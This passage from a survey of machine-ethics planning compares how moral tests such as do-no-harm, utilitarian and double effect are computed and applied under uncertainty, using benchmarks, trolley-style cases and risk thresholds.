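The penalty is the largest number of harms in the current state that any single sub-plan avoids, and *w* is a weight. The search postpones plans with a high penalty but never discards them, because a later action may undo the harm. Whenever a plan reaches the goal, the program applies the full do-no-harm test before accepting it.

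The benchmark was the version of Sokoban with a railway track. Some puzzles also had a cat, which the player could kill by walking onto its square or pushing a crate onto it. Each move cost 1.

- **Problem 1:** The player must push a crate onto the track to reach another one. He can prevent a crash by pushing it one square further. The cheapest plan costs 8, and the cheapest permissible plan that the programs found costs 10.
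- **Problem 2:** There is also a cat, and one train crash is unavoidable. The costs are 7 and 9.
- **Problem 3:** The short route kills the cat, and the harmless route is much longer. The costs are 5 and 22.
- **Problem 4:** This is Problem 3 with an unavoidable crash at the first step. The costs are again 5 and 22.

Benninger compared several versions of the program. The next table gives their search times in seconds when the search had no useful estimate of the distance to the goal. The time limit was one hour.

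| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary A*, ignoring harm | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| full penalty at every step | 0.571 | 4.400 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| penalty, stopping at the first avoidable harm | 0.009 | 3.523 | 0.321 | over 3,600 |
| penalty, storing the result of every sub-plan | 9.314 | 8.143 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| rough penalty, counting all harms | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.168 | 744 |
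| no penalty, testing only finished plans | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.216 | 851 |

In all but one case, testing only finished plans was faster than every version that checked for avoidable harm at each step, even though this moral guidance was meant to save time. The exception was Problem 3 with a standard distance estimate, where stopping at the first avoidable harm took 0.254 seconds and testing finished plans took 0.629. Testing finished plans was otherwise faster because a program can usually reject a bad plan much faster than it can approve a good one. If the player has killed the cat, the program only has to compare the plan with doing nothing, which is the first sub-plan it tries. To approve a plan that ends with some harm, it has to try every sub-plan.

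On Problem 4, testing only finished plans meant testing 4,674 of them. All but the last were impermissible, and the program could dismiss them quickly. Only the accepted 22-step plan required checking all 2²² = 4,194,304 sub-plans. The guided searches also checked sub-plans of unfinished plans. Because the crash was unavoidable, almost every state contained a harm, and these searches kept looking for a way to avoid it. Even with perfect guidance towards the goal, a search that checked each partial plan would have had to check 8,388,606 sub-plans.

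The rough penalty worked well because it skipped this. It counted the crash as a harm in every state, and adding the same penalty everywhere doesn't change which plan looks best. On Problem 3, the search with this penalty expanded 3,820 states in 0.168 seconds. On Problem 4 it expanded 9,553, so the final check must have taken nearly all of its 744 seconds. At that rate, a 30-step plan with an unavoidable harm would take more than two days to approve.

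The standard distance estimate helped less than it does in ordinary planning. On Problem 4, the program tested more finished plans with the estimate (5,619) than without it (4,674). The estimate ignores harm, so it kept rating the route over the cat as shorter. After rejecting one plan that killed the cat, the program would test nearly the same plan with a pause added before the death.

Benninger suggests merging sub-plans that lead to the same state. This could help a lot, because once the program skips one move, later moves often become impossible, and thousands of sub-plans leave the player on the same square.

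The benchmark had only four small puzzles, and the program tested them with separate "move" actions, which can make the test overlook a better sub-plan. The encoding that fixes this took too long to prepare. On one small example, translating it for the planner took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, and Benninger expected the harder puzzles to take hours. The permissible plans in the benchmark therefore passed a test that might have missed some ways of avoiding harm.

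### Whether a theory can ask for too much calculation

Stenseke concludes much more broadly from results like these that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The time needed to choose the best set of actions already grows exponentially with the number of actions, and it grows even faster if their order matters. Four actions give 15 possible sets but 64 possible sequences. Real agents must also predict uncertain effects, act on partial information, anticipate other agents and learn from examples, and each of these tasks has its own hardness results. Some planning problems with partial information and no time limit are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

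The argument assumes that a perfect machine must find an exactly optimal answer to every problem its theory poses. Stenseke defends this assumption by asking how close an approximation would have to be. A method might guarantee a result worth at least half the best one, but someone would still have to justify accepting half. This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to approximate the utilitarian test, but it has less force against principles that don't require the best outcome, such as the simple deontological rule. Computationally hard tests can also still be applied in small cases. All the tests in the table above are decidable, and a robot with a few actions and short plans could apply any of them exactly.

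Stenseke also proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis. Part of the thesis is that a moral theory meant to guide an agent should not pose problems that the agent lacks the time, memory or knowledge to solve. The thesis could also help us judge failures by distinguishing an agent that could not have worked out the right answer from one that could have but did not.

A utilitarian can accept this and still say that the utilitarian test determines which plan is right, even if a simpler rule is the best way to choose one in practice. Stenseke acknowledges that an agent may do better by utilitarian standards if it follows a different theory. A test's verdicts can therefore be correct even if complexity results show that a robot should not run it.

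Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, start from an agent that has to simplify. It chooses how much of the world to include, which they call breadth, and how many steps ahead to look, which they call depth. If *b* is the number of people and relationships in its model and *H* is the number of steps, the cost is

cost = α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ,

where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. Suppose all three constants are 1 and the agent can afford a cost of 120. With 10 people and relationships in its model it can look 11 steps ahead, but with 20 it can look only 5 steps ahead.

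In their example, a moderator oversees an online network with two extremists, two moderates and one "connector" who links them. Sanctioning someone immediately makes him less extreme but also causes resentment, which then spreads. Higher totals are better.

| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
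| no limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, because this quickly cuts the moderates off from the extremists. One who looks ten steps ahead also foresees that the connector's resentment will spread to everyone, and so does not sanction him. Too little breadth causes the same mistake. If the model treats the extremists and the connector as one group, the moderator cannot sanction the extremists without also sanctioning the connector.

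Modellers face limits of both depth and breadth when they write down a plan. They may forget the trolley's second movement (depth) or leave out the man on the side track (breadth).

Kanwal and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than Stenseke because their assumptions remove most of the problem's difficulty. Their agent knows the correct values and how the world works, and always finds the best action within its model. They mention that the agent might have to compare exponentially many courses of action, but they leave this out of their formula for the computation required. The resulting trade-off is gradual, so a little more computing time gives a little more breadth or depth.

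They treat ethical theories as different ways to use limited computing time. Utilitarians consider many people, contractualists (who ask whether an action can be justified to each person affected) think hard about a few, and deontologists save time by ruling out some actions in advance. They call these sketches caricatures. The larger problem is that they measure every strategy by how much total welfare it loses compared with an ideal agent. A deontologist who refuses to push the heavy man would still refuse if she had unlimited computing time, and her refusal would count as an error in this framework.

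### Getting a language model to draft the rules

Before any of these programs can run, someone has to write down the moral values, which takes human time as well. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, present a prototype that gives part of this work to a large language model. The user works through four stages:

1. She uploads a description of the planning problem, adds any assumptions, and names general principles such as beneficence or privacy.
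2. The language model drafts rules for that situation and explains each one. She can change, add or delete rules, and she rates the importance of their good and bad features from 1 to 5.
3. The model turns the rules into code, which she can correct. The software then converts the code into costs for actions.
4. An ordinary planner produces a plan with these costs. The screen shows it next to the plan that the same planner produces without them.

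The system comes with examples about self-driving cars, care of the elderly, and firefighting and rescue. Zhong and colleagues use the case of a car that could take an unauthorised short cut to explain why the rules have to fit the situation. The short cut may be justified if a passenger urgently needs a hospital, but not if he is on a leisure trip.

The planner treats the rules as costs and looks for the plan with the lowest cost, rather than testing whether a plan is permissible. It can therefore break a rule when every alternative has a higher cost. If every plan that reaches the goal involves a serious wrong, the planner will still return one of them, whereas the deontological test would reject them all. To prohibit an action absolutely, a user would have to remove it from the problem.

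The evidence so far concerns the language model's drafts. In an earlier evaluation with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an openly available model, the drafted rules scored 0.82 on a measure of sentence similarity, and the model produced working code 82.2 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional, and much stronger models have appeared since. The similarity score is also weak evidence that the rules are right, because a rule that lacks one vital exception can closely resemble the correct one. Zhong and colleagues report no user study and no test of whether the final plans were ethically better.

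The design relies on users to catch such mistakes by reviewing code in a specialised planning language, which Zhong and colleagues admit the intended users are unlikely to know. An expert in elderly care could probably spot a bad rule in English but might not notice that the code expresses a different rule.

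## Plans whose outcomes are uncertain

Lindner and colleagues assume that the agent knows what every action will do. But suppose the lever in the switch case jams one time in five, and the trolley then kills the five. Pulling it leads to a total of 4 with probability 0.8 and −4 with probability 0.2. The most direct way to extend the utilitarian test is to compare plans by their expected utility, which multiplies each possible total by its probability and adds the results:

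0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−4) = 2.4.

Doing nothing still totals −4, so the bystander must pull the lever.

A plan can have the highest expected utility even though the agent knows that some other plan would turn out better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. If relief is worth 5, a cure 10 and death −1,000, then A has an expected utility of about 5, while B and C each have 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would cure him. A program that applied the original test to each possible situation separately would never permit A.

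The proportionality condition can also use the expected total. If the lever jams six times in ten, pulling it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−4) = −0.8. The plan therefore fails the double-effect test, even though pulling the lever is the only chance of saving the five and has an expected utility 3.2 higher than doing nothing.

### Setting a limit on risk

Rules against harm are harder to extend. A strict do-no-harm test would forbid a plan whenever leaving out some action made a harm less likely. A robot could not drive Ben's medicine to him, because driving always carries some risk of an accident. The modeller can instead choose a limit *t* and permit a plan if, for every harmful fact *f* and every sub-plan,

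P(*f* after the plan) − P(*f* after the sub-plan) ≤ *t*.

For the Asimovian principle, the program would compare the plan with every available course of action, not only with the plan's sub-plans. It could detect harm used as a means by checking whether removing the harm lowers the probability of reaching the goal.

The simple deontological test needs no change when a lever might jam, because pulling the lever has the same value whether or not it works. But an agent may not know what kind of action it is performing. For example, a judge who sentences a defendant may not know whether they are punishing a criminal or an innocent person.

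Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways to apply an absolute prohibition when a plan's outcomes are uncertain. If the prohibition covers any action with the slightest chance of being the forbidden kind, judges can never convict anyone. If it covers only actions certain to be of that kind, it almost never applies. The third is to set a probability threshold between these extremes.

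A limit on risk can favour plans that are unlikely to work. With a limit of 5%, the bystander may not pull a lever that works 80% of the time, because this gives the man on the side track an 80% chance of dying, but she may pull one that works 4% of the time. Yet each percentage point of risk to him gives the five the same additional chance of survival in both cases.

### Small risks that add up

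Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a further objection to such limits. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers to save their victims but absolutely forbids killing anyone who endangers others by accident. You don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing.

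Suppose the limit is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then within the limit. But the probability that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, or 7.84%.

A test applied to each action permits both shots, while a test applied to the whole plan forbids them together.

Testing the whole plan was supposed to catch combinations such as using bleach with an acidic cleaner, where one action makes the other dangerous. Here neither shot affects the other. Huemer argues that if each of two actions is acceptable whether or not the agent performs the other, performing both should be acceptable too. A limit on the plan's total risk violates this principle. It also makes the verdict depend on how someone divides the work, because two robots with one target each would both pass.

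One reply is to accept this and limit the total risk of everything an agent does. Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.01% chance of killing someone on each trip. Its 513th trip would take the total risk above 5%, so the robot would have to stop, however carefully it drove. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. A juror who had already convicted someone on slightly doubtful evidence would need stronger evidence next time, and a large country could hardly punish anyone without exceeding the limit.

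Another reply is to limit the risk to each person. The two shots are then permissible together, because neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly killed. A do-no-harm test that checks each harmful fact separately would automatically limit risk in this way if the modeller recorded each skier's wrongful death as its own fact. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who has three ways to end a just war, each of which would save far more people than it killed. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant. He can bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all non-combatants or all combatants. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. The next table applies a limit of 10%.

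| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Chance that someone innocent dies | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| shoot the brother | 10.1%, fails | 10.1%, fails | 0.101 |
| bomb the building | 10%, passes | 10%, passes | 50 |
| destroy a random city | 10%, passes | 100%, fails | 1,000,000 |

A limit on the risk to each person permits the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the brother. A limit on the chance that anyone innocent dies rules out destroying the city, but bombing the building is still preferable to shooting the brother under that limit.

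In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney rejects a separate risk limit for combinations of choices. On this view, each choice is judged by itself, and a sequence of permissible choices is permissible. The agent may therefore shoot both skiers. The view need not permit producing the chlorine, because someone deciding whether to add the acidic cleaner already knows that there is bleach in the bucket. But it does give up a limit on the plan's total risk.

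Jackson and Smith ask what happens if you can shoot both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that you still face two choices, because you could have shot either skier alone. If the only options were to shoot both or neither, you would face a single choice with a 7.84% risk, which would fail the test. Whether you may fire the bullet that kills both therefore depends on whether you could have killed them separately. Tarsney accepts this as a serious drawback.

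Tarsney also gives a reason for setting the limit at a particular number. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. If you didn't promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If you did, keeping the promise is better than any ordinary benefit and breaking it is worse than any ordinary loss. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. The table gives the chance of reaching each level.

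| Result at least as good as | Paint (50% chance you promised) | Game (50%) | Paint (49%) | Game (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breaking a promise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| keeping a promise | 50% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

At 50%, painting dominates going to the game, so you must paint. At 49% it no longer does, because the game is more likely to give you at least 20. If you also thought your team might lose and spoil your afternoon, painting could still dominate at 40%.

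This argument gives the limit a basis, but the limit is far too lax for serious wrongs. A judge should not imprison someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that the argument sets only a minimum standard, which deontologists can supplement with stricter rules. They would then have to justify those rules in some other way.

Huemer's own solution is to give every wrong a finite weight. If wrongly killing someone counts as −1,000, a 4% risk of it counts as −40, and two such risks count as −80. The agent can weigh the total against the lives saved, and there is no risk limit for the combined risk to cross. This fits easily into a planner that already calculates expected utility. Tarsney objects that this solution gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. With finite weights, a large enough benefit would always justify killing an innocent person, which an absolute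 prohibition rules out.

### Finding the best policy that a moral rule allows

When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed sequence of actions is often a poor plan because the agent cannot react to what happens. Researchers therefore use Markov decision processes, which specify the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A solution is a *policy*, which gives an action for every state, such as pulling the lever again if it jams.

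Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), keep the task separate from the moral rule. The developer supplies a decision process for the task, an "ethical context" with the information the rule needs, and a moral principle that classifies every policy as moral or immoral. The program then finds the policy with the highest expected reward among the moral ones. They tried three principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

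- **Divine command theory:** the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state.
- **Prima facie duties:** each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a limit.
- **Virtue ethics:** every action must match what a moral exemplar did in the same state.

A simulated car chooses its route and speed through a city, where each road has light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. The "price of morality" is the reward lost by following the rule, given here as a percentage of the value of the best unrestricted policy.

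| Rule | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbidden: high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| forbidden: high speed, and normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| expected penalty of at most 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| expected penalty of at most 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| copy cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| copy cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

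The stricter ban and the rule to copy cautious drivers cause the same loss of value. The cautious drivers go at normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic, so copying them avoids the same states that the ban forbids. The ban represents divine command and the copying rule represents virtue, but the modeller's choice of examples makes them equivalent.

If the modeller forbids a state outright, any policy that might reach it fails, however small the risk. If every death were forbidden in the switch case, no policy would pass, just as no plan passes the Asimovian test. The penalty limit allows some risk, but it applies to the whole policy. Two 4% risks with a penalty of 1 each have a combined expected penalty of 0.08, so together they would exceed a limit of 0.05, although neither would alone.

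Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program a set of driving rules, once with the framework and once by changing the rewards. Every policy made with the framework followed the rules and was as fast as they allowed, while most of those made by changing the rewards either broke the rules or were slower than necessary. The experts also took less time with the framework, averaging 24 minutes rather than 45. These results are a good reason to keep moral rules separate from rewards, although seven people is a small sample and the researchers gave them the rules to implement.

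Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the moral rule as a logical formula that includes a probability. For example, a robot must have at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without entering a hazard first. Their program takes a decision process, a formula and a starting policy that satisfies the formula. It goes through the states one by one, discards actions whose chance of satisfying the formula is too low, and switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

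This method can get stuck on a policy that no single change improves. On a grid with six states, where the robot needed a 30% chance of reaching one of them, the method stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, although the best policy had a value of 78.71. Occasionally choosing an allowed action at random helped. For the rule about hazards, the method found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with the most successful setting.

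Makarova and Abbas's proof that every revised policy still satisfies the formula has a gap. Suppose a robot must have at least a 90% chance of delivering Ben's medicine. It has a 95% chance of crossing the street to his building. There it can take the lift, which always works, or the stairs, which are faster but succeed 92% of the time. The printed algorithm compares 92% with the required 90% and allows the stairs. But taking the stairs lowers the chance of success from the start to 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4%. As with the two skiers, each step can meet the standard while the whole plan fails it. The program could avoid this by recalculating the chance of success from the starting state before accepting a change.

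Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that a threshold such as 0.5 can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of a system's parts and from a broader argument about what level of safety is acceptable. A designer can use failure rates to work out what level of safety is achievable, but someone still has to decide whether that level is good enough.

### Looking back from each possible outcome

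Expected utility allows a good outcome to compensate for a bad one. In hypothetical retrospection, a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, the agent instead imagines each possible outcome and considers whether she could then defend her decision, given what she knew when she made it. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned this procedure into a program that takes the possible outcomes of each action, their probabilities, and one or more moral theories, then compares the arguments for each action from the standpoint of each outcome. They demonstrated it on an automated library.

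After drug B had killed John, Jill could not defend prescribing it, because she knew that drug A was safe. The bystander whose lever jams can defend pulling it, since the five would have died anyway. If the lever works, she can say that pulling it had an 80% chance of saving five people and killing one. The procedure organises the argument, but whether this defence is good enough depends on the moral theory.

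*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) extends this work from single decisions to policies. The modeller supplies a decision process with goals and costs, and ranks several moral theories, some of which may share a rank. A search program looks for a policy that is acceptable under this ranking and takes the goals and costs into account. The test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

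Uncertain outcomes create a separate problem for strict rankings of theories. If the highest theory prefers even the slightest reduction in the risk of a death, the theories below it matter only when the plans carry exactly the same risk. *Absolutism and its Limits* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, 2024) raises a similar question. People who would save one life rather than prevent any number of minor ailments still have to decide how to compare those ailments with a small risk to a life.

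### Working out intentions from behaviour

Huemer argues that the question of how much risk to allow also arises under double effect. An agent may know for certain that it does not intend to harm anyone innocent, but it may also intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. There is further uncertainty when a program checks another system whose goal nobody has stated.

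Uncertain outcomes are common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from rewards. Many such systems look up the action for the current state instead of planning. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that these systems can still have intentions, much as people can act intentionally out of habit. They cite a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, on which someone intends a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition does not mention planning, but it does require belief, and it is less clear that a system which only looks up actions believes anything about their results.

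Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention in terms of an agent's preferences, so a researcher has to know those preferences to apply the definition. Ward and colleagues (2024) developed a related definition that a researcher can apply by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. If a robot no longer pulls the lever when the five are guaranteed to be safe, it was pulling to save them. If it still pulls when the man on the side track is certain to die anyway, it was not pulling in order to kill him.

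MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Its score for wanting cheese is 0 if it moves at random, 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable. A double-effect test would have to distinguish seeking a death from avoiding one, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions, so the same cut-off would not suit both short and long tasks.

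Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes two measures for judging responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. *Agency* is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of an event that the system could have brought about. The *intention quotient* measures where the system's actual policy falls between them:

intention quotient = (actual probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

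Suppose a car's available policies carry a risk of hitting a pedestrian that ranges from 10% to 60%, and the policy it follows carries a risk of 20%. Its agency is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and its intention quotient is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.2, which is weak evidence that it intended to hit the pedestrian.

In the switch case with the unreliable lever, pulling the lever gives the five an 80% chance of survival and the man on the side track an 80% chance of death. If no one pulls it, both chances are zero. The intention quotient is therefore 1 for both saving the five and killing the man. A double-effect test that relied on this number would forbid pulling the lever, because it would treat the man's death, a side effect, as intended.

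To separate the two aims, a program has to examine what the system would do in other situations.

| Who is on the tracks | A robot that wants to save the five | A robot that wants to kill the man |
|---|---|---|
| the five ahead, the man on the side track | pulls | pulls |
| the five ahead, nobody on the side track | pulls | has no reason to pull |
| nobody ahead, the man on the side track | leaves the lever | pulls |

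Cano Córdoba also generates alternative scenarios to gather more evidence about intentions. A program could use the results to estimate the system's goal, then apply the conditions on intention and check whether any harm is a means to that goal. Because the estimate may be wrong, the modeller would also need to limit the chance of approving a system that intends harm. The test would also judge the system's whole policy, so a robot that pulls the lever to save the five might fail because of what it would do if only the man were on the tracks.

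## How the verdicts compare, and what to do when they conflict

The six tests disagree even about the trolley cases. The table gives their verdicts under the encodings by Lindner and colleagues, with every outcome certain.

| Test | Pull the lever | Push the heavy man | Do nothing, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| deontological | permits | forbids | permits |
| utilitarian | permits | permits | forbids |
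| do-no-harm | forbids | forbids | permits |
| Asimovian | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| do-no-instrumental-harm | permits | forbids | permits |
| double effect | permits | forbids | forbids, if it applies |

Strictly defined, a plan must reach the goal, so doing nothing isn't a plan. Under this definition, the bystander on the footbridge has only one plan, and only the utilitarian test permits it. An agent that follows any other test must abandon the goal.

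In the last column, the do-no-instrumental-harm test trivially permits doing nothing, because harm can be a means only to a goal that the agent achieves, and here she achieves none. The Asimovian test forbids doing nothing because she could have saved the five, even though saving them kills someone else.

Double effect forbids doing nothing, but only because the total utility of doing nothing is negative. If we accept that verdict, the bystander at the switch has a duty to pull the lever. But if the test covers only actions with both a good and a bad effect, as Mangan intended, pulling the lever is permissible but not required.

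### Which tests imply which

Three implications hold in every case:

- A plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes the do-no-harm test, because every sub-plan is one of the alternatives that the Asimovian test considers.
- A plan that passes the double-effect test also passes the deontological test, which is its first condition.
- A plan that passes the double-effect test also passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test, which is its fourth condition.

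No other implication holds between any two of the tests. Most of the counterexamples come from the push and four other plans discussed earlier. For the gunman, the table assumes that the modeller has not marked shooting as bad.

| Plan | Deontological | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm | Asimovian | Do-no-instrumental-harm | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pull the lever | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes | passes |
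| pull the lever that kills two when another would kill one | passes | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| shoot a doomed man for his watch | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| lie to Frank so that he exercises | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

The gunman's plan shows that even the strictest rule about avoidable harm does not rule out using harm as a means.

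The Asimovian and utilitarian tests are more closely related than they appear in the table. If no fact has a positive value, every plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes the utilitarian one, because any harm that remains after such a plan also remains after every alternative, so no alternative can have a higher total. If some facts have positive value, a plan can pass the Asimovian test and fail the utilitarian one because it misses an available benefit, as when a robot stays idle although it could play music that Ben would enjoy.

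### How much depends on the encoding

The deontological, do-no-instrumental-harm and double-effect tests permit pulling the lever but forbid pushing the man. However, a modeller can make all three permit the push by dividing it into morally neutral steps and recording the man's position and death separately.

The utilitarian, do-no-harm and Asimovian tests each give the same verdict on pulling the lever as on pushing the person, and neither change affects those verdicts. Their disagreement about whether saving five people can justify killing one therefore comes from the principles themselves.

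The harm tests also depend on where the encoding sets zero, because a fact counts as a harm only if its value is negative. In every row of the next table, survival is better than death by 2 for the one man and by 10 for the five.

| Values of survival and death | Total if she pulls | Total if she does nothing | Utilitarian on pulling | Do-no-harm on pulling | Double effect on pulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
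| the man 1 and −1, the five 5 and −5 | 4 | −4 | permits | forbids | permits |
| the man 0 and −2, the five 0 and −10 | −2 | −10 | permits | forbids | forbids |
| the man 2 and 0, the five 10 and 0 | 10 | 2 | permits | permits | permits |

With the values in the last row, a death counts only as the absence of something good, so the do-no-harm test would permit any killing. The test's definition allows these values, though no sensible modeller would use them for this purpose.

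Two programs may also use the same name for different tests. Krarup and colleagues say that a plan causes a fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Their do-no-harm principle therefore forbids the gunman's shot, which the version by Lindner and colleagues permits.

### Running several principles on one model

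In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) separate the facts of a case from the moral theory. One part of their program simulates what happens and another traces causes. A third, the theory of the Good, assigns values to events, and the last, the theory of the Right, determines which actions are permissible. A modeller can replace one part and keep the others.

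Their example is a doctor who must choose one of three treatments for a group of 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills. Berreby and colleagues ran eight principles on this case with two theories of the Good. In one, curing patients is good and killing them is bad. The other is based on respect for the right to life, so any outcome that doesn't kill a patient counts as good. The table lists the treatments each principle permits.

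| Principle | Good as curing | Good as respecting the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| no action with only bad effects | all | all |
| least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| benefits at least equal to costs | Beta, Gamma | all |
| act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| rule utilitarianism | all | all |
| no killing | none | none |
| Kant's second formulation | none | none |
| double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

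Act utilitarianism applies the same rule in both columns but switches from Gamma to Alpha. When only cures count as good, the totals are 15 − 20 = −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. Under the right to life, unchanged patients also count, and the totals become 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. Two utilitarians who count different outcomes as good could therefore disagree more sharply than a utilitarian and a defender of double effect.

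Some of the verdicts result from crude definitions. The Kantian rule forbids any action that leads to an event involving people unless that event is the action's aim. A patient whose condition doesn't change still counts as involved, so the rule would forbid a treatment that cured 99 people and left one unchanged.

The program gives these verdicts but does not choose a treatment. Letting the principles vote would not settle the choice in the first column, where Beta and Gamma would tie with four votes each. The result of a vote would also depend on which principles someone had included, and it would count the comparison of benefits and costs twice, because double effect already contains it. Berreby and colleagues judge single actions and leave plans to future work.

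### Ranking plans when every plan fails

A robot cannot always wait for someone to settle a disagreement between the principles, and sometimes no plan passes. One solution is to rank the plans, since among finitely many there is always at least one that no other beats. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) do this in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* and prove that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

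*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes the method for uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that its developers have already checked against the rules of the air. If those run out or fail, it gets new ones from a planner, labelled with the ethical concerns they might violate. The concerns are ranked, and violating a higher-ranked one is worse. The aircraft chooses the plan whose worst violation has the lowest rank. If plans tie, it chooses the one with the fewest violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares them at the next rank down.

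In one scenario, an aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land.

| Landing site | Ranks of the concerns it violates |
|---|---|
| field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| field with people | 5, 2 |
| empty public road | 4, 2 |

The agent rejects the field with people because landing there violates a concern at rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but landing among the power lines also violates a concern at rank 3, so the agent chooses the road.

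Dennis and colleagues verified a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or vanish at any time. They used model checking, which explores every state a program can reach. There were 54 states, and each property took 21 to 25 seconds to check. The four properties they list show that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. This is weaker than showing that the agent picks the best plan. For example, after turning left had failed, an agent could make an emergency landing, which has violations at ranks 4, 3 and 2, instead of returning to base, which has violations only at rank 4, and still satisfy all four properties. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of this kind could establish the stronger result.

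Such a proof also cannot show that the ranking is right. In a third scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue into a manned aircraft. The paper ranks hitting the manned aircraft as worst, and the agent turns left. But the printed program numbers the concerns in the opposite order, so by the paper's own definition the agent should continue into the manned aircraft. A proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed with either numbering. A scenario check, which Dennis and Fisher distinguish from such proofs, would reveal the reversed numbering because developers decide on the right action in advance and test whether the system chooses it.

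The method also doesn't help much in the trolley cases. It records whether a plan violates a concern but not how badly, and it treats allowing a violation the same as causing one. If the only concern is not to harm people, pulling the lever, pushing the man and doing nothing all violate it equally. Lindner and colleagues point out that the method judges plans by their consequences and doesn't consider whether harm is used as a means.

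### Ordered values over time

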